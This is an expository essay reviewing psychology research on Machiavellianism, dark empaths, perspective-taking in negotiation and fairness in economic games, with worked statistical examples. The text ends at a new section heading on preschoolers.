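Psychopathic traits predict harm better than either empathy or mentalizing does. Gillespie and Abu-Akel cite a review of research on about 77,000 people in which these traits correlated with dangerousness at .284. Poor mentalizing can't explain this correlation. In a simple linear model, if psychopathic traits led to danger only through poor mentalizing, the correlation between mentalizing and dangerousness would have to be −2.25 (.284 divided by −.126, the correlation between psychopathic traits and mentalizing), and no correlation can be below −1. Even if unreliable tests had halved the measured correlation between psychopathic traits and mentalizing, the required figure would still be below −1. Most of the danger must come from something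 else, such as impulsivity, indifference to punishment or the wish to dominate that Jones and colleagues found in callous boys.

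## Machiavellianism: do manipulative people read others better?

Machiavellianism is a personality trait marked by cynicism, willingness to deceive and calculated self-interest. It overlaps with psychopathy, but psychologists picture the typical Machiavellian as patient and the typical psychopath as impulsive. An example is an employee who flatters the boss for months, collects colleagues' secrets and reveals one just before a promotion decision. If skill at reading minds mainly helps people exploit others, Machiavellians should have plenty of it.

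The psychologists Richard Christie and Florence Geis drew on the writings of Niccolò Machiavelli to create a questionnaire that measures the trait. Their best-known version, Mach-IV, has 20 statements. *What is the emotional core of the multidimensional Machiavellian personality trait?* (Al Aïn, Carré and colleagues, 2013) sorts them into nine about deceiving people, nine about a cynical view of human nature and two about morality. People rate their agreement with each from 1 to 7, so total scores run from 20 to 140.

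Mach-IV measures what people think of manipulation, not how good they are at it. Someone can agree that flattery is the best way to handle people and still be bad at it. The scale is also rather imprecise. Researchers usually want a scale to have a Cronbach's alpha, which measures how consistent the answers to its items are with one another, of at least .7. In Al Aïn and colleagues' sample, alpha was .69 for the whole questionnaire, but only .51 for the deceit items and .41 for the cynicism items.

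### Why psychologists expected good mindreaders

One reason to expect manipulative people to read others well is that a lie works better when the liar knows what the other person already believes. Another comes from an evolutionary theory with a confusingly similar name, the Machiavellian intelligence hypothesis, which holds that primates evolved their intelligence mainly to deal with one another. The psychologist Nicholas Humphrey argued in 1976 that living among clever rivals takes more intelligence than finding food. In the 1980s, Richard Byrne and Andrew Whiten collected reports of monkeys and apes deceiving each other, for example by ignoring hidden food until a stronger animal had left. On this account, successful deceivers leave more offspring, which favors animals that can detect deception, which in turn favors subtler deceivers.

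Henrike Moll and Michael Tomasello proposed a rival account in 2007. They accept that competition shaped primate intelligence in general, but argue that cooperation shaped the abilities that only humans have. People hunt together, teach their children and point things out to each other, which requires keeping track of what others know and are trying to do. Some of the evidence is that chimpanzees competing for food take account of what a rival can see, but often fail to understand when someone helpfully points to where food is hidden. Human one-year-olds understand this kind of pointing.

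Both theories try to explain how the whole species got its abilities, so they don't predict whether the most manipulative people alive today are the best mindreaders. If almost everyone inherited the skill, people could differ in how willing they are to deceive without differing in how well they read minds. Finding out how well Machiavellians read minds would therefore neither confirm nor refute the Machiavellian intelligence hypothesis.

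### Direct tests

Paal and Bereczkei (2007), in *Adult theory of mind, cooperation, Machiavellianism*, found no significant correlation between Machiavellianism and mindreading skill in adults. They tested mindreading with stories in which participants had to follow what one character thinks another believes or wants. Better mindreaders tended to be more cooperative, while more Machiavellian people tended to be much less cooperative.

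Two papers from 2010 found that Machiavellians were worse at reading minds. Lyons, Caldwell and Shultz (2010), in *Mind-reading and manipulation*, used a similar story test and the Eyes Test, according to Al Aïn and colleagues, and found a negative correlation between Machiavellianism and performance. Ali and Chamorro-Premuzic (2010), in *Investigating Theory of Mind deficits in nonclinical psychopathy and Machiavellianism*, asked people to identify emotions from faces, eyes and voices, and more Machiavellian people did worse overall. Their three tasks measure emotion recognition, so the results don't show whether Machiavellians also misjudge what people believe or intend.

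Al Aïn and colleagues gave Mach-IV and the Eyes Test to 107 French adults aged 18 to 30. More Machiavellian people scored lower on the Eyes Test (*r* = −.25), though with this sample size the 95% confidence interval runs from about −.42 to −.06. The correlation was −.30 for the cynicism items and only −.12 for the deceit items, which was not significant. Poor reading of faces might therefore go with distrust more than with willingness to deceive, but the difference between the two correlations could easily be chance (*p* ≈ .08 on a standard test).

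Some of the deficit may come from Machiavellians' trouble with their own emotions. Al Aïn and colleagues also measured alexithymia, which is difficulty identifying and describing one's own feelings. It correlated at .42 with Machiavellianism and at −.26 with Eyes Test scores. From these figures, we can calculate the correlation between Machiavellianism and the Eyes Test among people with the same level of alexithymia:

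(−.25 − (.42 × −.26)) / √((1 − .42²)(1 − .26²)) ≈ −.16.

A correlation of −.16 is not statistically significant in a sample of 107. People who can't name their own feelings may also struggle to pick the right word for a stranger's, whether or not they are manipulative.

The results for children are mixed. Stellwagen and Kerig (2013), in *Dark triad personality traits and theory of mind among school-age children*, asked teachers to rate 146 American pupils in grades six to eight on statements such as "Is a flatterer" and "Lies if cornered". The children explained the characters' behaviour in 11 stories, many about deception. Machiavellianism was unrelated to their scores. Callous children did worse, and narcissistic children did better. A sample of this size has an 80% chance of detecting a correlation of about .23, so the study could have missed a weaker link. As with bullying, teachers may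 also have overlooked the most skilful manipulators.

Stellwagen and Kerig say that the few earlier studies of children also found no positive link. But McBride (2018) cites two studies that did find one. Al Aïn and colleagues suggest that the type of test matters, since children who are better at deceiving score higher on false-belief tasks but lower on faux pas stories. That is plausible, because a child can deceive someone without being able to tell that a remark was hurtful.

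### Are the questionnaires measuring the right people?

Most of these results are for Machiavellianism as a whole, which may hide the skilled long-term schemers the theory is about. *Re-conceptualizing Machiavellianism and Social-Cognitive Skills* points out that the usual questionnaires mostly measure hostility and poor self-control, so a rude, impulsive person can score high without being good at long-term scheming.

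To get around this, the researchers measured several components of Machiavellianism in 461 college students. They also tested how well the students judged individuals and predicted social behaviour in general. More planful students did better on both tests, and more antagonistic students did worse. Cynicism was generally unrelated to either skill, which is another reason to doubt the pattern in the French sample.

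This is the best evidence that some manipulators read people well, but their skill may have little to do with manipulation. Planning is also useful to nurses and wedding organizers, and careful people may just take more care over tests. To show that manipulativeness itself goes with insight, researchers would need to compare manipulators who plan with people who plan just as much but don't manipulate anyone.

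Machiavellians could also differ from other people in how often they think about others' minds. Al Aïn and colleagues cite several works that describe Machiavellians as excellent mindreaders. One of these, by Esperger and Bereczkei, looked at how readily people mention mental states unprompted, which is closer to propensity than to ability.

### What people say about their own empathy

The largest body of evidence comes from questionnaires. Shukla and Upadhyay pooled 14 studies of 5,328 people without psychiatric diagnoses. The table shows how each Dark Triad trait correlated with the two kinds of empathy, with 95% confidence intervals in brackets.

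| Trait | Cognitive empathy | Affective empathy |
|---|---|---|
| Machiavellianism | −.089 (−.145 to −.032) | −.291 (−.324 to −.257) |
| Narcissism | .061 (−.036 to .158) | −.134 (−.195 to −.073) |
| Psychopathy | −.229 (−.352 to −.106) | −.347 (−.429 to −.265) |

Of 100 people in the top half for Machiavellianism, about 47 would be in the top half for cognitive empathy and about 41 in the top half for affective empathy. The affective empathy result is more consistent, since all ten samples showed a negative correlation. For cognitive empathy, Shukla and Upadhyay estimate that the true correlation in a new study could be anywhere from −.239 to .061.

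They write that all ten correlations between Machiavellianism and cognitive empathy were negative, but their table includes a positive one of .13, from a Serbian sample. Recalculating their heterogeneity statistic from the table gives the published value only if the .13 is positive, so they must have entered it correctly, and the average is unaffected.

The slight deficit in these figures is almost no evidence that Machiavellians are worse than average at reading minds, because every study used self-ratings, which correlate at only about .10 with test scores. Given that correlation and the −.089 in the table, the correlation between Machiavellianism and tested ability could mathematically be anything from almost −1 to .98. For psychopathy, the self-rated deficit in the table is nearly twice the one Song and colleagues found on performance tasks.

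Duradoni, Gursesli and colleagues (2023) reviewed 23 studies in *Cognitive Empathy and the Dark Triad* and came to similar conclusions. About 80% of the correlations between Machiavellianism and cognitive empathy were negative and small or moderate, while more than half of those for narcissism were positive. Duradoni and colleagues question whether narcissists' answers are accurate. People who think they are better than others at everything will probably also think they are better at understanding people.

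The affective results are a little easier to interpret, because what people feel is partly a matter of what they report feeling. However, as with children who report their own bullying, some of the −.291 association could arise because some people are more willing to admit unflattering things about themselves, or pretend to be less feeling than they are.

### How people can manipulate without unusual insight

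Machiavellians often get what they want, which is puzzling if they aren't especially good at reading minds. In *Neural correlates of Machiavellian strategies in a social dilemma task*, Bereczkei, Deak and colleagues (2013) describe them as typically very successful in social dilemmas despite their deficits in mindreading. Stellwagen and Kerig report that most studies find them effective at deceiving people, and suggest that their advantage comes more from ruthlessness than from social insight.

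The simplest explanation is that Machiavellians try to manipulate people more often. Suppose a manipulator has only a 10% chance of fooling each person but tries it on 20 people. The chance of fooling at least one of them is 1 − 0.9²⁰, or about 88%. A much more perceptive person might have a 20% chance each time, but if scruples limit them to trying it on three people, their chance of fooling at least one is about 49%. There is some evidence that Machiavellians are more willing to try. Stellwagen and Kerig describe an earlier study of theirs in which teachers' ratings of children's Machiavellianism were unrelated to physical aggression but were the strongest predictor of relational aggression, such as damaging someone's friendships. This evidence is partly circular, because a teacher who has seen a girl spread rumours will rate her as manipulative for that reason.

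Most people also hold back because hurting someone makes them feel bad. In *Empathy deficits and trait emotional intelligence in psychopathy and Machiavellianism* (Ali, Amorim and Chamorro-Premuzic, 2009), participants looked at pictures of happy, sad and neutral people, and more Machiavellian participants had more positive feelings about the sad ones. Together with the low affective empathy in the questionnaire studies, this suggests that Machiavellian people find it less unpleasant to upset others. It isn't direct evidence about guilt, which is a feeling about something you have done yourself. Al Aïn and colleagues suggest that fear of punishment restrains Machiavellians more than morality does. If so, they should behave worse when they don't expect to get caught.

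Many manipulative tactics also work on almost anyone. Most people enjoy praise, so a flatterer doesn't need to know much about the target. Duradoni and colleagues suggest that Machiavellians and psychopaths rely on tactics that don't depend on empathy, such as seduction and intimidation. They infer this from the low empathy scores and didn't observe anyone manipulating others. The link between Machiavellianism and flattery is partly true by definition, because flattery counts as a sign of the trait in the questionnaires.

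Manipulators could also make up for a lack of insight by choosing the right victims. Someone who can't tell in advance which colleagues are gullible can ask ten of them for a small favour, then go back with a bigger request to the two who agreed. This is only a plausible guess, because the studies above didn't test whether Machiavellians do it.

Machiavellians may also succeed by watching their partners' behaviour closely. Bereczkei and Andrea Czibor argued this in 2012, mainly on the basis of economic games. Watching what someone does is easier than working out why. A player who notices that his partner gave generously in one round can exploit this in the next without knowing whether the partner is kind, naive or hoping for something in return.

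Some Machiavellians may still be very good at reading minds when it matters to them. They gain nothing by answering correctly in a test, so they may not try. Researchers could check this by paying participants for correct answers and seeing whether Machiavellians improve more than others.

### Skill as an amplifier of motive

Even if manipulative people don't read others better on average, the ones who do may manipulate more. We would expect this if social skill strengthens whatever motives a person already has. The best-known evidence comes from *The Jekyll and Hyde of Emotional Intelligence* (2011), two studies by Stéphane Côté and colleagues. They measured emotion-regulation knowledge, which is knowing what works to change how people feel, such as whether a joke will calm an angry customer or make things worse.

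In the first study, people played a social dilemma, a game in which what is best for each player is bad for the group. Players who saw being moral as an important part of their identity behaved more prosocially, and this link was stronger among those who knew more about regulating emotions. The second study was about interpersonal deviance at work, meaning behaviour that harms colleagues. Employees who were more Machiavellian did more of this, and the link was again stronger among those who knew more about regulating emotions.

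A simple equation shows what this means. Let *D* be deviance, *M* Machiavellianism and *K* knowledge:

*D* = *a* + *bM* + *cK* + *dMK*.

Each extra point of Machiavellianism goes with *b* + *dK* more deviance. Côté and colleagues found that *d* was positive, so this increase is larger for people with more knowledge. If knowledge restrained everyone equally, *d* would be zero and *c* would be negative. Each extra point of knowledge goes with a change in deviance of *c* + *dM*, which can be negative for people who score low on Machiavellianism and positive for people who score high.

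According to *Dr. Jekyll and Mr. Hyde*, an Association for Psychological Science press release on the research, the popular idea that emotional intelligence amounts to good character goes back to a mid-1990s book. The two studies are good evidence against that idea but weaker evidence about mindreading, because knowing how to calm someone down is different from noticing that they are upset. Still, people who are good at one will often be good at the other. The studies also tested the two halves of the claim separately, with different people and different kinds of behaviour. Finding both effects in the same group would be more convincing.

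Effects like this are also hard to detect. Suppose Machiavellianism correlated with deviance at .35 among people with above-average knowledge and at .15 among the rest. That would be a large difference in practice, but researchers would need about 690 people to have an 80% chance of detecting it.

### Dark empaths

A "dark empath" is someone who scores high on both the Dark Triad traits and empathy. Heym, Kibowski and colleagues introduced the term in *The Dark Empath* (2020) after surveying 991 people online, many of them students or paid survey-takers. They used latent profile analysis, a statistical method that groups people with similar scores, and found four groups: 128 people with strong dark traits and low empathy, 175 dark empaths, 357 "empaths" with weak dark traits and high empathy, and 331 "typicals" with weak dark traits and average empathy.

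Heym and colleagues found that dark empaths are not especially dangerous, even though they understand the people they want to exploit. The researchers asked 301 of the participants how often in the past year they had excluded people, made malicious jokes at their expense or made them feel guilty.

| Group (number of people) | Social exclusion (10 to 50) | Malicious humour (9 to 45) | Guilt induction (6 to 30) |
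|---|---|---|---|
| Strong dark traits, low empathy (17) | 26.35 | 23.94 | 17.47 |
| Dark empaths (31) | 16.00 | 14.45 | 10.32 |
| Typicals (117) | 14.38 | 12.79 | 8.39 |
| Empaths (136) | 14.18 | 11.76 | 8.29 |

Dark empaths were much closer to ordinary people than to the group with strong dark traits and low empathy. They tried to make others feel guilty far less often than the low-empathy group did. We would expect the opposite if empathy made manipulation more effective and therefore more tempting, since inducing guilt requires some idea of what will make a person feel guilty. The questionnaire measured affective as well as cognitive empathy, so sharing other people's feelings may have restrained the dark empaths. Or skilled manipulators may need fewer attempts, and the questions were about how often people did these things, not how well they worked. The low-empathy group also had only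 17 members.

The dark empaths may not have been especially empathic, either. All the scores were self-ratings, and in another part of the sample, dark empaths scored higher on grandiosity than the low-empathy group, so some of them may overrate how well they understand people.

It is also unclear whether dark empaths are a distinct type. In latent profile analysis, researchers have to choose how many groups to look for, and the statistics that guide this choice gave different answers. One test supported five groups, while the Bayesian information criterion (BIC) kept improving up to six, the largest number tried. Heym and colleagues chose four because the fifth group would have contained only 1.8% of the sample, too few people to study.

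The method can also find groups where there are none. The BIC and a related measure, the AIC, differ by *k*(ln *N* − 2), where *k* is the number of quantities the model estimates and *N* is the number of people. For the model with a single group, the published values differ by 78.4, so *k* is 16. That covers one average and one variance for each of the eight traits but no correlations between them, so the model assumes that traits are unrelated within a group. Traits are in fact related, since callous people tend to be manipulative too. The model can only account for this by adding groups, so it would divide people into "types" even if everyone lay on a smooth continuum.

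We would also expect many people to score high on both dark traits and empathy even if they didn't form a distinct type. If the two correlate at −.2, a little more strongly than the average of the six correlations in Shukla and Upadhyay's analysis, about 22% of people would be in the top half on both (1/4 + arcsin(−.2)/2π). Heym and colleagues classified about 18% of their sample as dark empaths.

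Profiles also depend on which traits go into the analysis. *The Sociable and the Deviant* (2025) used the same method on the Dark Triad and six broad personality traits, in three studies of 792 people, and found five profiles, including "social narcissist" and "dark social recluse". It didn't include empathy, so it didn't test for the dark empath. A better test would drop the profiles, measure mentalizing with a task, and check whether Machiavellianism predicts successful manipulation more strongly among people who do well on that task.

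## Taking an opponent's perspective in negotiation and competition

Studies of Machiavellian or callous people compare existing personalities, so it is hard to tell what causes what. Social psychologists also run experiments in which they ask randomly chosen participants to imagine a situation from another person's viewpoint, then see whether those participants behave differently from the rest.

A few sentences of perspective-taking instructions can't make anyone much better at reading minds, though. They change what people pay attention to, like reminding the car salesperson to think about his customer. This is closer to a brief boost in people's propensity to read minds than in their ability to do it.

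### Imagining how someone in need feels

The psychologist Daniel Batson used these instructions to study altruism. In an experiment he and Miho Toi published in 1982, students listened to an interview with a student who had broken both legs in a car accident and fallen behind in a course. Some tried to imagine how she felt, and others tried to stay objective. Those who imagined her feelings reported more concern and were more likely to offer to help her catch up, especially if they could easily avoid her afterwards.

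Many later experiments also compared imagining with staying objective. As McCullough (2019) points out in *Empathy*, this comparison can't show whether imagining raises concern or staying objective lowers it. To find out, researchers need a third group that gets neither instruction.

*Is Empathy the Default Response to Suffering?* (McAuliffe, Carter, Berhane and colleagues, 2020) is a meta-analysis of 85 papers. The table shows, in standard deviations, how much more concern the first group in each comparison reported than the second.

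| Comparison | Results pooled | Difference in concern | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imagining the other's feelings, against staying objective | 107 | 0.68 | 0.61 to 0.76 |
| Imagining oneself in the situation, against staying objective | 17 | 0.56 | 0.37 to 0.75 |
| No instructions, against staying objective | 13 | 0.45 | 0.35 to 0.55 |
| Imagining the other's feelings, against no instructions | 18 | 0.08 | −0.02 to 0.17 |

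The average participant who imagined the other person's feelings reported more concern than about 75% of those who tried to stay objective. Most of this gap arises because staying objective lowered concern, by 0.45 standard deviations compared with no instructions. Imagining the other person's feelings raised it by only 0.08, which was not statistically significant.

The direct comparison gives a larger difference, 0.68, partly because it comes from a different set of studies. This figure may also be too high, because McAuliffe and colleagues found more significant results among those studies than they would expect from the sample sizes, which is a sign of publication bias. Most of the corrections they tried for this bias did not change their conclusions.

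Most people therefore seem to feel concern for someone in distress without prompting, and asking them to imagine that person's feelings adds little. One reason may be that their concern is already high, which leaves little room for it to increase. In a preregistered experiment that McAuliffe and colleagues describe, participants who received no instructions rated their concern at 5.67 on a scale from 1 to 7. The meta-analysis covers only what people said they felt, so it doesn't show whether imagining someone's feelings leads them to help more.

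Batson's participants had no reason to wish the other person ill, but opponents often do. McAuliffe and colleagues found some sign that imagining someone's perspective adds less concern, or even reduces it, when the person belongs to a group the participant sees as different. They suspect this was chance, because it didn't appear in the much larger set of studies that compared imagining with staying objective.

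### Selling a petrol station

In *Why It Pays to Get Inside the Head of Your Opponent*, Galinsky, Maddux and colleagues (2008) had 152 business students negotiate in pairs over the sale of a petrol station. The buyer's maximum price was below the owner's minimum, so they couldn't agree on price alone. But the owner needed money for a sailing trip and a job when he came back, and the buyer needed people to run the station. They could agree on a lower price if the buyer also offered the owner a job.

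The students' private briefings didn't point out this solution. The researchers gave three groups of buyers different instructions, which the owners didn't receive. One group tried to understand what the owner was thinking and his interests and purposes in selling. Another tried to understand what he was feeling, and a control group concentrated on their own role. The researchers counted a deal as successful if the price was within the buyer's limit and the agreement included at least one other term, such as a job.

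| What the buyer considered | Pairs | Successful deals | Owner's satisfaction with treatment (1 to 7) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Own role | 23 | 9 (39%) | 5.0 |
| Owner's feelings | 28 | 15 (54%) | 6.3 |
| Owner's thoughts and interests | 25 | 19 (76%) | 5.7 |

Buyers who considered the owner's thoughts reached deals significantly more often than the control group. The difference was 37 percentage points, but there were so few pairs that the 95% confidence interval runs from about 11 to 63. Considering the owner's feelings did not significantly increase deals, though it left owners the most satisfied. The difference between the two approaches was also not significant (*p* = .089), so the experiment supports thinking about the other side more strongly than it supports ignoring its feelings.

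The instruction to consider the owner's interests and purposes may also have given the buyers a hint, because the solution lay there. A buyer might do as well if a colleague just suggested asking the owner why he was selling.

In an earlier study with 35 pairs, Galinsky and colleagues used the same exercise but gave no special instructions. Pairs who rated themselves as more inclined to take others' perspectives were more likely to reach a deal (*p* = .050). This is weak support, because the analysis used eight predictors and only 11 pairs failed to reach a deal. The students also filled in the questionnaire a week after negotiating, so those who had succeeded may have rated themselves higher because of it.

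### How both sides can gain

Suppose the owner won't take less than £500,000, because he needs £450,000 for his trip and £50,000 to live on while he looks for work afterwards. The buyer can pay at most £470,000. If the buyer promises him a job on his return, the owner no longer needs the £50,000 and can accept £460,000. The buyer was going to hire a manager anyway, so the promise costs little. They could miss this solution if they discussed only the price, because it depends on why the owner wants the money.

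Negotiators can also gain by logrolling, which means trading concessions on issues they value differently. Galinsky and colleagues tested this in a third study, in which 146 business students played recruiters and job candidates and negotiated over eight issues. The candidate could earn up to 4,000 points for a large bonus and 1,600 for a long holiday, while the recruiter could earn up to 1,600 for a small bonus and 4,000 for a short holiday. If they meet halfway on both issues, and the points rise evenly, each gets 2,800. If the recruiter gives way on the bonus and the candidate gives way on the holiday, each gets 4,000.

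This time only the recruiters received the different instructions.

| What the recruiter considered | Recruiter's points | Candidate's points | Total | Pairs reaching the maximum of 13,200 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Own role | 5,515 | 5,446 | 10,961 | 12% |
| Candidate's feelings | 5,092 | 6,619 | 11,711 | 22% |
| Candidate's thoughts | 6,220 | 5,930 | 12,150 | 40% |

Pairs in which the recruiter considered the candidate's thoughts had a significantly higher total than the control pairs, but not significantly higher than pairs in which the recruiter considered the candidate's feelings. The difference from the control pairs is good evidence that telling negotiators to consider the other side's thoughts can help them find trades that benefit both sides.

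Galinsky and colleagues also conclude that recruiters who considered the candidate's thoughts did better for themselves, but this is less certain. Those recruiters scored 705 points more than the control recruiters, with a standard error of about 690, judging from the published averages and approximate group sizes. The paper's significance test adjusts for the candidate's score. When two candidates score equally, the recruiter with more points must belong to the pair with the higher total, so the adjusted test mostly repeats the finding about totals.

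When recruiters considered the candidates' feelings, the two sides' combined score rose, but the candidates got all of the gain. The recruiters scored slightly lower than the control recruiters, though the difference was not significant. Still, the pattern suggests that feeling for an opponent can make a negotiator generous and leave them somewhat worse off, while thinking about the opponent's interests need not.

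Whether perspective-taking or empathy is more useful probably depends on the task. Debra Gilin, one of Galinsky's co-authors, later led research that included a war game in which players decided each round whether to disarm or attack. According to Scientific American's *Empathy in Negotiations Can Both Help and Hinder*, people who habitually consider other viewpoints did better in the war game, while empathy was more useful in a game about forming coalitions.

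### When the other side is a rival

When negotiators divide a fixed resource, one can gain only at another's expense. In that situation, considering the others' viewpoints can lead people to judge a smaller share fair for themselves but take more. Epley, Caruso and Bazerman (2006) reported this result from a series of experiments in *When perspective taking increases taking*. According to the Harvard Program on Negotiation's *The Darker Side of Perspective Taking*, participants judged how to divide a scarce resource fairly. Half said how much it would be fair for them to take. The other half first considered what would be fair for the others, then wrote down a fair amount for each party.

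Those who considered the others judged a smaller share to be fair for themselves. But when they could take some of the resource, they took more than people who had thought only about their own share. Epley and colleagues call this "reactive egoism", meaning selfish behaviour in response to the selfishness people expect from others. The effect was weaker in cooperative settings.

Suppose four fishing companies share a fish stock that can support a total catch of 100 tonnes. A manager who thinks only about her own boats might consider 35 tonnes fair for her company. If she thinks about the other three companies, she may see that 25 is fairer. But she may also wonder how much they will really take. If she expects them to take 35 tonnes each, she may decide to take 40 before the fish run out.

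In *The Good, the Bad, and the Ugly of Perspective Taking in Groups*, Caruso, Epley and Bazerman (2006) similarly suggest that the effect occurs because thinking about competitors brings to mind cynical ideas about how people behave. Related work on sharing credit suggests that people tend to overestimate their own contribution to a group, and that thinking about what the others did can correct this. But Caruso and colleagues argue that it can also increase conflict if people who believe they have done most of the work notice how little everyone else seems to have done.

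Competition may also lead perspective-takers to cheat. Pierce and colleagues (2013; abstract reposted on Bownds's blog, 2013) argued that taking someone's perspective amplifies the existing relationship, encouraging kindness between people who are cooperating but making competitors more suspicious and readier to use unethical tactics to protect themselves. They tested this in studies of underhand negotiation tactics, deceiving a partner, and cheating on word puzzles.

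The Association for Psychological Science's *The Dark Side of Empathy* describes the puzzle experiment, in which participants recalled either a competitor or someone they had cooperated with. They then worked on four anagrams and reported how many they had solved. Only two could be solved, so anyone who claimed more was lying. Among participants who had taken the other person's perspective, those who had recalled a competitor were more likely to exaggerate.

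This method can catch liars without anyone watching them, but it misses someone who solved one anagram and claimed two. The result fits less well with the explanation that people cheat to avoid being exploited, because inflating a puzzle score doesn't protect anyone from a competitor they have only remembered. Thinking about a rival may instead make people want to win any contest.

Comparing competitors with cooperators also can't show by itself that perspective-taking caused the cheating, since remembering a rival could cause it without any perspective-taking. Pierce and colleagues address this by reporting an interaction, meaning that the effect of perspective-taking differed between the two settings. But an interaction can arise because perspective-taking increases cheating against rivals, reduces it among cooperators, or both.

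Epley's and Pierce's teams found the same moderator using different tasks, which makes the general pattern more believable than either paper alone would. The sizes of their effects, and of Galinsky's, are less certain. If considering the owner's thoughts really raised the rate of petrol station deals from 39% to 59%, a study would need about 97 pairs in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the increase, and Galinsky and colleagues had only about 25.

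"Competition" also covers too many situations to explain when perspective-taking is harmful. The petrol station buyer and owner were opponents too, and each wanted a better price. Telling people to take an opponent's perspective seems to help when the two sides can discover something that would benefit both, and to backfire when they can discover only that the other side may take what they want. A direct test would give the same instruction in both situations and keep everything else the same, including how friendly the opponents are.

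### Does the instruction make people more accurate?

Most people think that imagining another person's perspective helps you understand them. In *Perspective Mistaking*, Eyal, Steffel and Epley (2018) asked 336 people to predict the results of experiments that instructed participants to do this. About 68% expected the instruction to make participants more accurate, while 16% expected it to make them less accurate.

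The three psychologists then ran 25 experiments, and telling people to take another person's perspective did not reliably improve their accuracy. In the first 15, participants identified emotions from faces, postures or the Eyes Test, told real smiles from fake ones, or judged whether people on video were lying. Some tried to adopt the other person's perspective, and a control group received no special instructions. Across these experiments, the perspective-takers were 0.26 standard deviations less accurate than the control group (95% confidence interval 0.12 to 0.40). The average perspective-taker did better than only about 40% of the control group.

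The participants tried to follow the instruction. They reported making more effort than the control group to take the other person's perspective, and they gave less weight to their own knowledge when judging where Vicki would look for her violin.

Relying less on your own viewpoint doesn't necessarily make you better at judging someone else's. Eyal and colleagues point out that people who live together often have similar tastes. A woman who likes bowling may well be right to assume that her husband does too, and if she sets her own taste aside and tries to imagine his, she may replace a good guess with a worse one. Many earlier experiments missed this because they used situations in which people were known to disagree, such as buyers and sellers. In those situations, relying less on your own view will make you more accurate even if you have learned nothing about the other person.

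Nine further experiments tested whether the instruction works better when people know something about each other. Participants predicted the opinions or preferences of romantic partners or strangers they had just met. The perspective-takers' guesses were slightly further from the other person's answers, by 0.16 standard deviations. Two other measures of accuracy showed no significant difference.

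In one experiment with couples, the instruction to take a partner's perspective changed people's guesses about the partner's opinions without clearly making them more accurate. The guesses correlated with people's own opinions at .57 in the control group and .37 among perspective-takers. But they correlated about equally well with the partner's actual opinions, at .48 and .46. Perspective-takers got more answers exactly right, 6.0 out of 21 against 4.9, but when the researchers repeated the experiment with other couples, they got slightly fewer right than the control group.

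In the experiment most like a negotiation, business students acted out a performance review. One played a manager who expected promotion, and the other played a partner in the firm who had doubts. After talking for 20 minutes, each guessed what the other thought. When guessing the manager's chance of promotion, students told to take the other's perspective were off by 28 percentage points on average, compared with 21 for the control group. The difference just missed significance (*p* = .059), and the other three questions showed no clear difference. The instruction therefore had no measurable benefit, even after a conversation with someone whose interests partly conflicted with the student's own.

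In the last experiment, one member of each of 104 couples predicted how the other would answer 20 opinion questions. Some could first ask their partner about all or half of the questions. Others spent about five minutes writing about a day in their partner's life from the partner's point of view. A control group used whatever strategy they liked. Asking improved accuracy, but imagining the partner's day did not. It isn't surprising that asking helped, since the partners were revealing their answers. But the improvement shows that imagining didn't fail just because accuracy was already as high as it could get.

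### From the instruction to the skill

These results make it hard to use perspective-taking experiments as evidence about skilled mindreaders. If telling people to take someone's perspective doesn't make them more accurate, any change in their behavior must have another cause, such as greater concern, greater suspicion or more attention to what the other side wants. People who are naturally good at reading minds may not behave like people who have just tried to imagine someone's thoughts.

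The harm could even come from reading people badly. Eyal and colleagues note that perspective-takers in Epley's competitive experiments overestimated how selfish their partners would be. In the fishing example, the manager takes 40 tonnes because she expects the other companies to take 35. If they planned to take 25 and she could tell, she would have less reason to take more than her share. A selfish manager might take extra anyway, but one who only wanted to protect her company would probably be fairer if she were better at reading her rivals.

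The benefits at the petrol station may not come from better mindreading either. Galinsky and colleagues note that a pair can't reach a deal unless the buyer draws out information and recognizes its value. A buyer who has just thought about the owner's purposes may be more likely to ask about them. That would fit the experiment with couples, in which people became more accurate by asking. Pierce's participants, by contrast, couldn't check their suspicions because the person they were thinking about wasn't there.

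Eyal and colleagues tested brief instructions, so their results don't rule out that months of practice, as in the ReSource Project, could improve skill at reading minds. To test how this skill affects negotiation, researchers could measure how accurately each negotiator guesses the other side's interests before the talks begin. They could then compare accurate and inaccurate negotiators when there is a hidden trade to find and when there is only a fixed sum to divide. If accurate negotiators found more trades but also took more of the fixed sum, that would suggest people use the skill for whatever goal the situation rewards.

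## Fair offers in economic games: concern or calculation?

A buyer who offers a petrol station owner a good deal may care about the owner, or may just want him to accept. Negotiation experiments rarely reveal which. Economists use simpler games to separate the two motives, and researchers now have language models play them too. In these games, two people divide some money, and the researcher changes what the second person can do about an unfair split.

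### Three games

In the dictator game, one player receives some money and decides how much to give to another player, who can't refuse or retaliate. A purely selfish dictator would give nothing, but most people give something. Tschechne (2013), in *Take a Bite or Resist?*, an article about research on children's social behaviour, puts the average gift at 20% to 30% of the money.

In the ultimatum game, one player (the proposer) offers a share of a sum of money to the other (the responder), who can refuse it and leave both with nothing. A responder who cared only about money would accept a single coin, but many people refuse shares they find insulting. Tschechne reports that proposers usually offer 40% to 50% and that responders often refuse offers of less than 30%.

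In the trust game, one player can send money to another. The experimenter triples the amount sent, and the second player decides how much to send back. The sender has to predict whether the second player will return enough to make the risk worthwhile. The second player doesn't need to predict anything. If the two play only once, sending money back brings no reward, so the second player is like the dictator in a dictator game, except that they have just received a favour.

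Suppose Maria gives 2 of 10 coins as a dictator and offers 5 of 10 in the ultimatum game. The only difference is that the other player can refuse in the ultimatum game, so she offers the extra 3 coins for strategic reasons. A person's strategic fairness is *U* − *D*, where *U* is what they offer in the ultimatum game and *D* is what they give as a dictator.

Maria's skill at reading minds affects *U* but not *D*. Suppose each coin she offers, up to five, raises the chance that the responder accepts by 20 percentage points. If she offers *x* coins, with *x* no more than five, she keeps 0.2*x*(10 − *x*) coins on average.

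| Maria's offer | What she keeps if he accepts | Chance that he accepts | What she keeps on average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 8 | 40% | 3.2 |
| 3 | 7 | 60% | 4.2 |
| 4 | 6 | 80% | 4.8 |
| 5 | 5 | 100% | 5.0 |
| 6 | 4 | 100% | 4.0 |

If Maria assumes that the responder will take anything, she has no reason to offer more than the 2 coins she would give as a dictator. If she realizes how likely he is to refuse a low offer, she offers 5. She would still give 2 as a dictator, since nobody can refuse, so she hasn't become any kinder. Better mindreading could also make her offer less. If she can tell that this particular responder would accept 3 coins, she has no selfish reason to offer 5.

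If mentalizing makes people care about others, better mindreaders should give more in both the ultimatum game and the dictator game. If it only helps them calculate, they should make higher ultimatum offers when responders are likely to refuse low ones, but shouldn't give more as dictators.

### Preschoolers who understand false beliefs

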